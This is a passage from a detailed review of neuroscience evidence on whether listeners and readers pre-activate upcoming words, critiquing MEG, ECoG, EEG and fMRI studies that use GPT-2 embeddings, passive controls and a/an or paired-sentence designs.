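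Schönmann and colleagues answered that passively representing a stimulus, as a picture of its sound frequencies does, is different from actively generating a prediction. They rewrote about 60% of the paper around this distinction. Their reply is right about the method. In the calculations above, the brain does not know that "Holmes" tends to follow "Sherlock"; only the analyst's regression has learned that, from thousands of examples. The same regression might well succeed on recordings from someone who speaks no English, because their auditory cortex would still respond to the sound of "Sherlock".

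The reviewer is also right that human listeners, unlike sound recordings, learn these statistics and may well use them to prepare for the next word. But the analysis gives a positive result whether or not they use them this way.

### A benchmark for future studies

Schönmann and colleagues propose that encoding before word onset should count as evidence for prediction only if it is stronger in the brain than in a passive control. Neither their own MEG recordings nor the published podcast results meet this standard. They add that MEG is noisy and that cleaner recordings, such as ECoG, might meet it. The same standard would apply to decoding, though they did not try to decode the next word from the preceding sound.

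Applying the benchmark fairly is difficult because brain recordings contain a lot of noise and sound files contain almost none. Suppose a brain area would score 0.3 before word onset in a noiseless recording, and the sound scores 0.2. If noise cuts the area's score to a third of that, or 0.1, the area fails the benchmark even though it carries more usable information about the next word than the sound. Dividing by a noise ceiling would help, but researchers usually estimate the ceiling by playing people the same audio repeatedly, and after the first time people know which words are coming.

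A brain can also pass the test without predicting. The control describes each word with nine numbers, while a listener's brain retains far more about what it has heard, including meaning, grammar and earlier sentences, all of which are related to the next word. The brain could therefore outperform the sound control simply because it retains more about what came before.

Schönmann and colleagues also state the criterion in terms of information, saying that pre-activation should make brain activity more informative about the coming word than the stimulus itself. Even a perfect predictor would fail this test if it were applied strictly. Unless listeners already know the story, they can predict only from the speech so far and their general knowledge of the language, so their brain activity can't contain more information about the next word than the complete preceding speech. Prediction converts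 information already in the context into a form closer to the coming word, which may make it easier for a regression to use. Whether brain activity is more informative than a control therefore depends heavily on how much of the context the control includes.

The benchmark is still useful as a minimum. If a nine-number summary of the sound shows as much encoding before word onset as the brain does, the brain's result adds no evidence for prediction. If the brain shows more, it still has to be compared with richer controls, such as the static embeddings of many earlier words. The researchers also suggest choosing moments, or writing materials, in which the dependencies would produce no effect or the opposite one.

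### What the controls leave standing

One reviewer wrote that the study doesn't establish whether dependencies explain all of the encoding before onset or only part of it. Schönmann and colleagues accept this, but say they set out to test a method, and that showing whether pre-activation happens would take a different study. They also accept the large body of work suggesting that people predict as they listen and read. Antonello similarly asks for experiments that intervene on causes, because encoding models can only find correlations.

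Schönmann and colleagues also did not test Goldstein and colleagues' finding that overall brain activity before a word is higher when GPT-2 is more confident. That finding does not involve an embedding of the coming word. It might have a passive explanation too, for instance if speakers pronounce words differently in predictable contexts, but testing this would need a separate control.

Most of the remaining evidence for prediction comes from responses during or after a word. *Quantifying the Influence of Lexical Surprisal on Acoustic Speech Encoding* provides an example from EEG. The same people heard degraded speech with and without first hearing a clear version of it. They understood it better after the clear version, and a word's predictability then had more influence on how their brains encoded its sound. The speaker's speed and pronunciation were the same in both conditions, so they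 can't explain the difference. But this effect occurs while people are already hearing the word, so it doesn't show what their brains represented before the word began.

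## Checking when the signal appears and whether its code matches

A passive control shows how much encoding before word onset can arise without prediction, but not what the brain's activity in that period represents. If the brain pre-activates a word, this activity must match the pattern the word evokes once the listener hears it. An ordinary encoding analysis can't test for that match because it fits a separate regression at each time point. The regressions for 500 milliseconds before onset and 300 milliseconds after it could both predict brain activity better than chance while using quite different properties of the word.

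Azizpour and colleagues compared the two directly, using the MEG recordings of the three Sherlock Holmes listeners and Goldstein and colleagues' ECoG recordings. They took embeddings from layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, reduced each to 50 numbers and tested each regression on a separate stretch of the story. Brain scores peaked about 300 milliseconds after a word began and were positive as early as a second before it.

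In *Signatures of prediction during natural listening in MEG data?* (2024), the first version of their study, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues reported that the early signal in the MEG data disappeared when they removed repeated word pairs and used arbitrary vectors. This evidence is limited because only about two and a half hours of speech remained, and the scores were also no longer significant after word onset, when the listeners were certainly processing the word. In the 2026 version, the team removed the pairs but kept GPT-2's embeddings, and the early signal persisted.

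### Fitting a model at one moment and testing it at another

Temporal generalisation means fitting a model at one moment and testing it at another. Suppose two unrelated numbers, *a* and *b*, describe each word, and both have a variance of 1. The signal at one electrode also has a variance of 1, and it depends on the word differently at different times:

- 500 milliseconds before onset: 0.1*a* + noise
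- 100 milliseconds before onset: 0.1*a* + 0.1*b* + noise
- 300 milliseconds after onset: 0.2*b* + noise

With enough data, a regression at each moment finds these weights. Testing all three regressions at all three moments gives nine scores:

| Fitted at | Tested at −500 ms | Tested at −100 ms | Tested at +300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 ms | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| −100 ms | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| +300 ms | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

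The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the ordinary brain scores. All three are positive, so an analyst who looked only at these would report encoding at both moments before the word. The bottom row tests for pre-activation. If the brain had already activated the word's usual pattern, the model from 300 milliseconds after onset would also work before the word. It works at 100 milliseconds before the word but fails at 500 milliseconds before (bottom left), where the signal contains information about the coming word, but in a different code.

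A code that stays the same for a while produces a square of positive scores, but one that keeps changing produces them only near the diagonal (Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues, 2025, *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*).

### A brief match just before the word

Azizpour and colleagues computed this table for 151 moments, from two seconds before each word to two seconds after. Models fitted to activity at the 300-millisecond peak predicted earlier activity only in a narrow window just before onset. The team estimates that this overlap accounts for at most 400 milliseconds of the early signal, which began about a second before the word.

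They then tried to remove the overlap by using a regression to predict the activity at each moment before a word from the activity after it, and subtracting that prediction. The overlap vanished, but most of the encoding before onset remained. They concluded that activity before and after onset relies on distinct representations, and that this rules out pre-activation as a shared source.

The subtraction supports that conclusion less well than the table does. Brain activity changes gradually, so activity just before a word resembles activity just after it whatever the word is. Suppose the two correlate at 0.5, and the brain really has activated the word early, with a signal of 0.1*b* before onset and 0.2*b* after. The regression subtracts half of the later activity, or 0.1*b*, and no trace of the pre-activation is left. Now take a moment much further from onset, where the two signals have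 only the word in common. They correlate at 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the regression subtracts 0.02 × 0.2*b* = 0.004*b* and leaves nearly all of it. The procedure can therefore erase real pre-activation close to the word and barely touch it further away. (Using many later moments at once removes more, but only as much as the recording reveals about the word.)

The brief overlap may be pre-activation, or it may come from gradual change in the signal or from smoothing of the data. If it is pre-activation, it isn't trivially short, because a new word begins about every 230 milliseconds in these stories.

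The brain's code for a word also keeps changing after the word begins. Gwilliams and colleagues recorded MEG from 21 people who listened to two hours of stories, and decoded 54 features of the language. They could decode features of speech sounds for 184 milliseconds on average, but each activity pattern lasted only 64 milliseconds. For word-level features such as part of speech, the figures were 536 and 224 milliseconds. Gwilliams and colleagues suggest that these changes let the brain hold several words at once without confusing them. The changes also mean that there is no single code for a word that early activity ought to match, as Azizpour and colleagues acknowledge. But their table covers every moment after onset, and they found little generalisation from any of those moments to the period before the word.

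The method can detect early activation. In *Neural Evidence for Action-Related Somatosensory Predictions*, people made a movement and then felt a touch on one finger. The movement was the same whichever finger was touched. Models trained on brain activity from 300 to 800 milliseconds after the touch could identify the expected finger from activity 150 to 100 milliseconds before it. Models trained on activity from before the touch could do so starting 300 milliseconds before it. The expectation therefore first appeared in a different format and only later came to resemble the response to a touch.

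One of the three reviewers of the speech study made this objection in general terms. In many theories, the brain stores predictions in a compressed or abstract form, or as probabilities, which need not look like the response to the word itself. If those theories are right, the missing match rules out only an early replay of the word's own pattern. Azizpour and colleagues agreed and promised to say so more clearly, but they argued that their other analysis is also evidence against abstract predictions.

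### Adding the next word to the model

That analysis tracks a forecast score over time, which is the gain from adding one or more future words to an encoding model of the current word. The score doesn't require the code to match. If the brain represents the next word in any format that a linear regression can detect, the gain should be present when the current word begins.

The next word's embedding began to improve predictions of brain activity only after about one word's length, roughly 230 to 300 milliseconds into the analysis window, when the listener was already hearing that word. Each further word helped only once the narrator had reached it. GPT-2's embedding of the current word already contains predictive information about the next one, which might have left the next word's embedding with nothing to add, but the result was the same with GloVe. It was also the same at ECoG electrodes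 in the inferior frontal gyrus, where Goldstein and colleagues had found strong early encoding. The team also reran the MEG analysis using only locations that had shown some gain in the first 230 milliseconds, which biases the test towards finding an effect, and still saw no noticeable improvement.

This is hard to reconcile with the team's earlier finding. After they removed the influence of earlier words from each embedding, the remainder still predicted brain activity before the word. If that remainder is unrelated to the current word's embedding and predicts the signal, adding it must improve the prediction, though the improvement may be tiny. When two unrelated predictors correlate with a signal at 0.10 and 0.03, their best combination correlates at √(0.10² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.104. The second predictor's effect is easy to see by itself, but it adds only 0.004 to the combined correlation. Compressing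 the added words into 50 numbers could easily lower the correlation by more than that.

Goldstein and colleagues had also run a very similar comparison on the same podcast recordings, using arbitrary vectors, and found a significant gain. The absence of a visible gain is therefore good evidence that upcoming words don't contribute much to these recordings, but not that they contribute nothing, so it can't rule out predictions in every linear format.

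### Lingering traces of past words

The results for past words were different. Adding the previous word's embedding improved the score even after the current word had begun, and adding words from further back also helped, but less. Azizpour and colleagues point out that gradual change in the signal should affect past and future words alike, so it can't explain the difference between them. They interpret the result as "postdiction", the idea that the brain keeps earlier words available and revises its understanding of them as more speech comes in.

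A reviewer found this interpretation unconvincing. People often recognise a word only around its end, when the next word begins, and fitting its meaning into the context takes longer. So a response to the previous word during the current one may just be normal processing of the previous word. The reviewer also noted that the effect of the previous word seemed to stop at about the end of the current one, whereas a lasting trace should continue over several words. The team replied that the word two places back also improves the score after the current word begins, beyond what the previous word adds. They accept that slow processing could also explain this.

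When a word begins, the brain is still responding strongly to the previous word, so an analyst testing for prediction has to look for signs of the new word within that lingering response.

### Why fMRI gave a different answer

Caucheteux and colleagues found that adding future words raised fMRI brain scores by 23%, but the same approach produced no gain in recordings that are far more precise in time. Azizpour and colleagues offer an explanation that still allows for some prediction. The fMRI team combined the embeddings of all the words within each 1.5-second scan. (Azizpour and colleagues put this at about eight words, but at the stories' average pace it is nearer four.) The combined embedding describes the general meaning of a passage more than any single word. The fMRI gain might therefore reflect an expectation about where the passage is going, which recordings dominated by responses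 to single words would miss. Azizpour and colleagues cite work by Toneva and colleagues in which fMRI reflected the combined meaning of several words and MEG mostly reflected individual words.

Combining words could also create the gain without any prediction. Suppose the topic of the passage accounts for a fifth of the variance in each word's embedding, and the rest is specific to the word. Adding up four words multiplies the topic's variance by 16, but the word-specific variance by only four, because the word-specific parts partly cancel. The topic then accounts for half the variance of the sum. If a brain area only follows the topic, the sum of the present words gives the regression one rough measurement of that topic, and the words a few seconds later, on the same topic, give it another. Using both predicts the area's activity better, although the area anticipates nothing. The real regression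 also included earlier scans, which would supply much of the same information, so this effect alone may fall well short of 23%. But it adds to the problem that the listener had already heard the "future" words by the time the blood responded.

fMRI and ECoG seem to share a good deal of information about language. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that language models fine-tuned to predict fMRI responses also became better at predicting ECoG, even when the fMRI data had only one scan every four seconds. The finding doesn't show whether any of this shared information concerns upcoming words.

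The MEG recordings could help decide between the explanations. Researchers could blur them to the time resolution of fMRI, combine the embeddings in the same way and then add the future words. If a gain appeared, it would come from the blurring, since the unblurred data showed none. Azizpour and colleagues did not try this.

### An incomplete case

The journal *eLife*, which publishes reviews alongside preprints, called the findings valuable but the evidence for the main conclusions incomplete, partly because detail was missing. When one reviewer asked how the team had removed the relation between activity before and after onset, the team discovered that two sections of their methods had been lost during formatting.

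Another reviewer raised three points about the analysis:

- The team gave GPT-2 only the last 50 tokens as context, fewer than earlier studies. In Goldstein and colleagues' typing test, GPT-2's agreement with people kept improving up to about a hundred words, so a longer context might matter, especially for predictions several words ahead.
- They left out words that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. These tend to be longer and rarer words with more specific meanings, which listeners may anticipate differently from "the" or "of". But they make up only about 6% of the Sherlock Holmes text.
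- They gave few significance tests or measures of noise. This is the most serious omission, because the case against prediction depends on two results close to zero, and readers can't tell how large an effect the analyses would have missed.

The team promised to use a longer context, include the missing words and add the tests. *eLife* lists the April 2026 preprint as not revised, so the conclusions are still based on the original analyses.

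### What decorrelating the embeddings achieves

Azizpour et al. and Schönmann et al. agree that encoding before onset doesn't show pre-activation. Jakub Szewczyk is an author of both studies. They disagree about the part of the early signal that remains after earlier words are removed from the embeddings. Azizpour et al. describe it as a separate relation between a word and the activity before it. Schönmann et al. expect it even from a system that can't predict, as their sound control showed.

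Their explanation also predicts the change of code. Because nouns often follow "the", a regression fitted just before nouns captures brain activity during "the", while one fitted after noun onset captures activity during the nouns themselves. If the two patterns differ, a regression fitted to one will fail on the other, as happened in the recordings. A real expectation in an abstract format would produce the same failure. Temporal generalisation can therefore be evidence against pre-activation, but it can't distinguish an expectation in another code from a brain that only responds to what it has heard.

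A positive result wouldn't be conclusive either, because "pine" and "tree" have similar meanings. Even without prediction, a model of the response to "tree" should partly work on the response to "pine", just before "tree" begins. Temporal generalisation therefore needs a passive control as much as ordinary encoding does. Gwilliams and colleagues ran one by trying to decode their 54 features from the sound of the stories. They couldn't decode word meanings or parts of speech, but they could decode features of sentence structure at some moments, which coincided with the silences where sentences begin and end.

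### Early responses to nouns

Some researchers still interpret early signals as anticipation. In *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, Kölbl, Rampp and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG and MEG at the same time from 29 people listening to about 50 minutes of a German science fiction audiobook. They averaged the brain's response to each class of word, for example across 1,376 nouns and 936 verbs, and compared it with the average around random moments in the story. They did not use embeddings to predict the signal.

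In EEG, a response began before the onset of nouns, adjectives and proper nouns, but not of verbs. In MEG, only nouns produced a significant peak around onset. Kölbl and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners prepare for nouns in particular. The general pattern was similar in a first group of 19 listeners and a second group of 10, so it probably isn't due to chance.

Random moments control for noise, but not for the brain's response to the words just before a noun. Many nouns follow an article or an adjective, and four in five adjectives in this audiobook came before a noun, so the response to those words would appear in the average before nouns but not in the average around random moments. Researchers could check for this by averaging the loudness of the narrator's voice around the same nouns, but Kölbl and colleagues report no such test.

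Kölbl and colleagues also kept only activity between 1 and 4 cycles a second, using a filter that spreads a brief response both forwards and backwards in time. A cycle at these frequencies lasts between a quarter of a second and a full second, so part of a response that started after the noun could show up before it. Predictability doesn't explain the pattern well either. Nouns were much easier for the language model Llama 3.2 to predict than the other three classes, but the early EEG response was about as large for adjectives and proper nouns as for nouns. Kölbl and colleagues advise caution and say that the early effects may partly reflect the method.

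### Two latency windows across a model's layers

In the conference abstract *Are predictable words processed earlier?*, Desbordes, Piron and colleagues (2026) studied the same three Sherlock Holmes listeners using larger language models from the LLaMA family. They represented each word with two embeddings, one taken after the model had read the word and one taken from the preceding text alone, so the second contained only what the model could anticipate. They then found when each layer of the model best matched the brain.

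Deeper layers matched later brain activity with both kinds of embedding. With the anticipatory kind, the match split into two periods, one at or near word onset and another about 500 milliseconds after onset. In both periods the layers matched in order of depth, and this progression was faster in the early period. The order was clearer for predictable words in the early period and for unpredictable words in the late one. Desbordes and colleagues suggest that the brain goes through the same steps for every word, but starts sooner and finishes faster when it can predict the word.

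The ordinary response to the previous word could explain the timing of the early period more simply. The anticipatory embedding comes entirely from words the listener has already heard. In these recordings, brain scores peak about 300 milliseconds after a word begins, and the next word begins after about 230 milliseconds. The response to the previous word should therefore peak about 70 milliseconds into the current one, near its onset.

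The difference between predictable and unpredictable words is harder to explain this way, but the two also tend to follow different kinds of words, and the brain's responses to those earlier words may have different time courses. The abstract mentions no passive control. It lists separating the contributions of sound, vocabulary, grammar and meaning as work in progress. Even with these separated, the analysis would need a comparison with the ordinary response to the previous word, for instance by matching predictable and unpredictable words on the words that come before them.

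## Sentences built to separate a prediction from its context

Each word in a podcast or audiobook is related to the words before it in too many ways for an analyst to correct for all of them afterwards. Some researchers therefore write their own sentences so they can vary what a reader expects while controlling the rest of the text.

### An article that doesn't fit the expected noun

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the English rule that "a" comes before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. In 2005, DeLong, Urbach and Kutas recorded EEG from 32 people as they read sentences at two words a second. One sentence began "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly". When other people were asked to continue it, 86% wrote "a", and when they were given the "a" as well, 89% wrote "kite". In the EEG experiment, the sentence continued with either "a kite" or "an airplane".

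"An" means the same as "a", so it should be just as easy to fit into the sentence. It is a surprise only to someone who already expects a word that starts with a consonant sound. The two versions are also identical up to the article, so a lingering response to the earlier words can't explain a difference between them. A larger N400 at "an" would therefore suggest that the reader had prepared the word "kite", including its first sound, and not just the idea of a kite. (Researchers have since tried the same rule on language models, where they can alter the supposed prediction itself.)

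DeLong and colleagues found this effect, and the more predictable the article was, the smaller the N400. They concluded that readers prepare the forms of upcoming words in proportion to how likely those words are.

The statistical evidence for this conclusion was weak. *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) points out that the original analysis reduced 2,560 readings to ten averages, one for each tenth of the predictability scale. At one electrode, the correlation across these ten averages was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92.

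Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine British laboratories, with 334 people in the final analysis. They registered their main analyses in advance. With the original method, no laboratory found the effect at the electrodes where DeLong and colleagues had reported it, and in most of them the trend ran the other way. The team also used a better method, which keeps every reading separate and allows for differences between people and between sentences:

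| Word | Change in the N400 from 0% to 100% predictable | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Article ("a" or "an") | 0.29 microvolts | −0.08 to 0.67 |
| Noun ("kite" or "airplane") | 2.22 microvolts | 1.76 to 2.69 |

Judging from the published graphs, the original effect of the article ("a" or "an") was about 1.25 microvolts. Even the smaller effect of 0.29 microvolts may be partly noise, because a difference of 0.16 microvolts appeared before the article, where the two versions of each sentence were still identical. The readers did know the rule for "a" and "an", since mistakes such as "an kite" produced a strong response in every laboratory in a follow-up experiment.

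### What the reanalyses changed

An unpublished commentary by Yan and colleagues used a logarithmic scale for predictability and found a small but significant article effect in the nine-laboratory data (p = 0.015). Nieuwland and colleagues replied that this scale also strengthened the spurious difference before the article. They added that the result depended on articles nobody had produced in the guessing task, and that the true predictability of such articles is hard to estimate.

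In *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading*, Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020) combined their 2005 data with data from two of their later experiments, giving 88 people and about 12,000 readings of an article. They fitted a regression at each of 26 electrodes every 8 milliseconds, starting 1.5 seconds before the article appeared. Including the article's predictability improved the fit between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the article appeared, mainly towards the back of the head, but not before the article appeared. They call the analysis exploratory because they already knew the results of earlier analyses of the same data.

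Urbach and colleagues agree that the effect, if real, is small. They add that their group didn't find it in young adults reading at 3.3 words a second or in older adults reading at two words a second. So the two teams disagree less about the size of the effect than their conclusions suggest. Readers may sometimes prepare a word's first sound, but the a/an evidence doesn't show that they do so routinely.

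It doesn't show that they rarely do it either, because "an" doesn't rule out "kite"; the sentence could continue "an old kite". Nieuwland and colleagues found that in large collections of English text, a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only 33% of the time. A reader who expected "kite" could still expect it one word later, without revising the prediction of the noun.

Articles that mark gender avoid this problem. Spanish "una" fits "canasta" (basket) but not "costal" (sack), however many adjectives come in between. Several studies have found that the brain responds differently to an article whose gender doesn't match the expected noun. In some, the difference was a larger N400, and in others it was a later response of the opposite sign. Nicenboim, Vasishth and Rösler (2020) write that these inconsistencies and recent replication attempts cast doubt on how robust the phenomenon is. A gender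 effect would show that readers had prepared the noun's grammatical gender, which is less specific than its sound.

*Semantic prediction in language comprehension* (Freunberger and Roehm, 2016) compared German verbs in their expected form and in an ungrammatical one, as in "the slick ball was easy to catches". The N400 depended on how predictable the verb was but not on its form. Freunberger and Roehm concluded that readers had predicted the meaning and not the exact word.

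### Two sentences that lead to the same word

An article effect is still a response to a word the reader has just seen. To look for the prediction itself, Wang, Kuperberg and Jensen (2018) wrote 120 pairs of Mandarin sentences for *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns*. The two sentences in each pair led to the same final word, but in nearly all pairs they shared no other content words. For example, "In the crib there is a sleeping" and "In the hospital, there is a newborn" both lead to "baby". In a separate test, an average of 88% of people completed a sentence with the expected word.

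Twenty-six people read the sentences one word at a time during MEG. Each word appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 800 milliseconds. At least 30 other sentences came between the two sentences in each pair. Only one of the two ended with the expected word. The other ended with a plausible alternative, such as "child" instead of "baby", so that nobody saw the expected word twice.

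At each moment, the researchers correlated the pattern of activity across 269 sensors for one sentence with the pattern for another, which requires no embeddings or trained regression. If three sensors read 2, 5 and 1 for the crib sentence and 3, 6 and 2 for the hospital sentence, the correlation is 1, because the readings rise and fall together across the sensors. The researchers averaged these correlations over the pairs of sentences that led to the same word, and compared the result with the average over 28,560 pairs that led to different words.

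Patterns were more alike when the sentences led to the same word, with an average correlation of 0.074, compared with 0.067 when they led to different words. The difference was tiny but fairly consistent, appearing in 18 of the 26 readers. It lasted from 120 to 515 milliseconds after the second-to-last word appeared, beginning while "sleeping" or "newborn" was still on the screen and continuing into the blank that followed. It was absent for the last 485 milliseconds before the final word.

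Next, the researchers compared how activity rose and fell over that period at each location in the brain. These time courses were also more alike for sentences with the same expected word, most clearly in the left inferior temporal lobe, which earlier work links to word meaning. The effect extended into the hippocampus and the left cerebellum, but MEG locates such deep sources poorly, and the researchers advise caution about them.

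The design compares two stretches of brain activity that followed different words. It uses no regression that could learn which sounds tend to come before "baby", so it avoids the main weakness of the podcast studies.

### Contexts that share a meaning

Both contexts are still about infants. A context can make "baby" predictable only by being related to babies, so two contexts that do this will usually be related to each other.

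Suppose, using invented numbers, that the meaning of each context correlates at 0.5 with the meaning of "baby", and that the contexts are otherwise unrelated. They then correlate with each other at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose also that a reader's brain represents only the context, and that its activity correlates with the context's meaning at 0.2. The activity for the two sentences will then correlate at 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01, compared with zero for unrelated sentences. A brain that predicts nothing could therefore produce a larger difference than the 0.007 that was measured.

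Wang and colleagues reply that the contexts were related throughout, but the difference appeared only after the second-to-last word. One word earlier, the correlations were 0.066 when the expected word was the same and 0.068 when it differed. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because second-to-last words like "newborn" often make the topic clear. The researchers matched these words for frequency, visual complexity and word class, but not for meaning.

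They also ran a stricter comparison on a small subset of the sentences. Some pairs had exactly the same second-to-last word but led to different final words. If the similarity came from the word on the screen, these pairs should have been the most alike. The pairs with the same expected word were again more alike (0.072 versus 0.063), but with so few sentences, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

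### Category, meaning and form

Later experiments varied what the expected words had in common. One, the EEG and MEG study, used sentences that lead readers to expect either a living thing or a lifeless one. "The lifeguard cautioned the" could continue with many words, but nearly all of them would name a person or an animal. The same objection applies here, since a sentence about a lifeguard cautioning someone is already about people before the next word appears.

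Homographs, words with the same spelling but unrelated meanings, offer a way around it. Wang, Brothers and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating the pre-activation of word meaning and form during sentence comprehension*, wrote 84 sets of three English sentences:

- "I went to deposit the check at the" (bank)
- "His college was very expensive, so he had to take out a student" (loan)
- "The muddy sides of the river are called the river" (bank)

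The sentences about a check and a student share a topic but lead to different words, while those about a check and a river have no topic in common but lead to the same string of letters. A brain that represented only the context would not be expected to respond similarly to the second pair.

Thirty-three people read the sentences during EEG, with a new word every 700 milliseconds. The pairs with related meanings produced more similar activity than unrelated sentences did from 391 to 309 milliseconds before the final word. This held even against unrelated sentences whose second-to-last words were equally close in meaning. The pairs that led to the same spelling produced more similar activity from 53 to 8 milliseconds before the final word. No reader saw the same homograph twice, so a response to the printed word can't have caused the match.

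The homograph result is the best evidence here that readers prepare a word's form, because shared meaning can't easily explain it. But the effect is brief and fairly weak (p = 0.025), and it comes from a single experiment. Wei and colleagues found similar evidence in Chinese idioms, where EEG patterns were more alike when the expected endings shared a final syllable.

Wang and colleagues interpret the gap of about 300 milliseconds between meaning and form as a sign that predictions pass from higher levels of language to lower ones. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues dispute the size of this gap in *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions*. They argue that people process homographs more slowly than other words, so homographs may also delay the prediction of form. They add that the brain might activate related words because it has already predicted "bank", rather than as a step towards predicting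 it. In support, they note that the 2018 study found signs of the specific word earlier than the homograph study found signs of either meaning or form. But the timings are hard to compare because the two studies used different recording methods and reading speeds.

Their own experiment avoided homographs. Thirty-one people read 94 Spanish sentences, two leading to each of 47 nouns. The researchers compared all 4,371 pairs of sentences and used a regression to estimate how the similarity of brain activity depended on whether the expected nouns were the same, how close they were in meaning, and how alike they were in spelling. For example, "dog" is close to "cat" in meaning and to "doll" in spelling.

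Meaning had its effect first, about 660 milliseconds before the noun. Spelling and then the specific word followed, all within about 30 milliseconds. Spelling and the specific word had a further effect in the last 120 milliseconds. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues conclude that meaning does come before form, but by much less than 300 milliseconds.

The evidence for the order of the effects is weaker than the evidence that some signal is present. The individual effects lasted between 6 and 20 milliseconds, and the researchers had filtered out all activity faster than 30 cycles a second. One cycle at that speed takes 33 milliseconds, which is longer than any of the early gaps they report between effects. The gaps also don't quite match the peak times given for the same effects. The contexts are still a problem too, because the researchers chose different themes for the two contexts in each pair,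 but "The cat was being chased by the" and "I bought bones at the pet store for my" are both about pets.

### Slow sentences and deliberate guessing

People normally read about four words a second. In these experiments they read one or two, nearly always in sentences with an obvious ending, and they may well have started guessing on purpose. Wang and colleagues chose the slow pace and obvious endings to make sure people would predict. They say their 2018 study doesn't address whether people predict when nothing encourages them to.

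Deliberate guessing may not be very different from what happens in ordinary reading. Chiu, Hubbard and Federmeier (2026), in *Probing Prediction-Related Processes in Language Using an EEG Word Stem Completion Paradigm*, cite a study by Lai and colleagues in which some people tried to predict how sentences would end and others just read them. Predictability affected the N400 similarly in both cases, though more strongly when people were trying to predict. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the N400 occurs after the word appears.

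Chiu and colleagues studied guessing directly by showing people the first three letters of a word and asking them to complete it. In an earlier test, 90% of people had completed "sch" as "school", while "pre" had led to 48 different words. EEG activity varied with the entropy of the possible answers before any completion appeared. Goldstein and colleagues reported a similar finding about confidence before a word, but in Chiu and colleagues' study the experimenters knew that people were preparing a word. Neither result shows which word people had in mind, and activity might also vary because some memory searches are harder than others.

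The paired sentences mainly show that one expectation of "baby" resembles another, not that either resembles the response to the word itself. They are therefore evidence for an expectation about a specific word, but not necessarily for pre-activation. In the 2018 study, the patterns also changed from moment to moment, so two expectations of the same word matched only when the researchers compared them at the same delay.

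### Surprise after the word arrives

How strongly the brain reacts to unexpected words in natural speech is another kind of evidence. *A hierarchy of linguistic predictions during natural language comprehension* (Heilbron, Armeni and colleagues, 2022) analysed EEG from 19 people who listened to an hour of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and MEG from the three Sherlock Holmes listeners.

They used GPT-2 to test two ideas about how people predict. One is that listeners occasionally guess a single word. A guess that a word with probability p will come next fails with probability 1 − p, so the average response should rise linearly as p falls. The other is that listeners continually weigh many possibilities and respond in proportion to surprise, −log p. The two ideas differ most for unlikely words. When p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance of a wrong guess barely changes, from 0.99 to 0.999, but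 surprise rises from 6.6 to 10 bits.

Surprise predicted the recordings better for words in general, including function words, not just where the context made one word obvious. The response peaked at about 400 milliseconds, as the N400 does.

Heilbron and colleagues then separated the ways in which a word can be unexpected. From GPT-2's probabilities for the next word, they worked out how likely each part of speech was, which meaning to expect on average, and how likely each speech sound was. They tested whether each kind of surprise improved the fit after they had included the others and the overall surprise of the word:

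| What was unexpected | Main response in EEG | Where MEG located it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sound | 100 to 500 milliseconds after the sound | Small areas, mostly temporal |
| Part of speech | 200 to 500 milliseconds after the word began | Small areas, mostly temporal |
| Meaning | 600 to 1,100 milliseconds after the word began | Widely spread areas |

All three improved the fit in each MEG listener, except that the effect of speech sounds was only marginal in one listener. The exact timing and location of the effects varied considerably among the three people. Heilbron and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts at several levels at once.

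The rival explanation is that unexpected words are harder to integrate, meaning harder to fit into what the listener has understood so far. After "coffee with milk and", "dog" is less likely than "sugar", but it also makes less sense, so a listener who had predicted nothing would still have trouble with it. Nieuwland and colleagues say that integration difficulty could also explain the strong noun effect in their own experiment, so they relied on the article before the noun.

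Heilbron and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the distance between each content word's embedding and the average embedding of the words before it. "Sugar" is close to "coffee" and "milk", while "dog" is far from both. Surprise still improved the fit, and they conclude that difficulty with integration can't account for it. This conclusion is too strong, because an average of embeddings ignores word order and most of what a sentence means. "Salt" would also be close to "coffee" and "milk", but it would be hard to make sense of in that sentence. GPT-2 uses far more of the context, so its surprise values may capture difficulties with integration that the simpler measure misses.

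This objection applies less to the result for speech sounds, since a single sound has no meaning to fit into the sentence. Heilbron and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the next sound. When someone hears "fly a" and then the start of a word that could be "kind" or "kite", word frequency alone favours "kind", but the sentence favours "kite". Predictions that used the sentence matched the brain recordings better. Listeners therefore use the sentence while they are still recognising a word. But the recordings show their response only after each sound, and by then the sentence could have helped them choose between "kind" and "kite" even if they had expected neither.

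## Brain activity before people produce their own words

Brain activity before a word may help cause that word when people speak or type, but not when they listen or read. Speaking and typing are therefore the closest human counterparts to a language model generating text.

Slips of the tongue show that people prepare speech ahead. *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words* (Krasa, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says "blushing crow" instead of "crushing blow". The first word starts with the sound meant for the second, so the speaker must already have had the second word ready. The open questions are whether the brain activity recorded before a word is part of that plan, and how far ahead it reaches.

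### Single neurons before speech

In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded 272 neurons in five people who were awake during brain surgery. The neurons were in a part of the left prefrontal cortex involved in planning words. The participants described pictures, and highlighting on the screen indicated whether to say, for example, "The cat was chasing the mouse" or "The mouse was being chased by the cat". They composed each sentence without hearing it first, but the picture largely determined the words.

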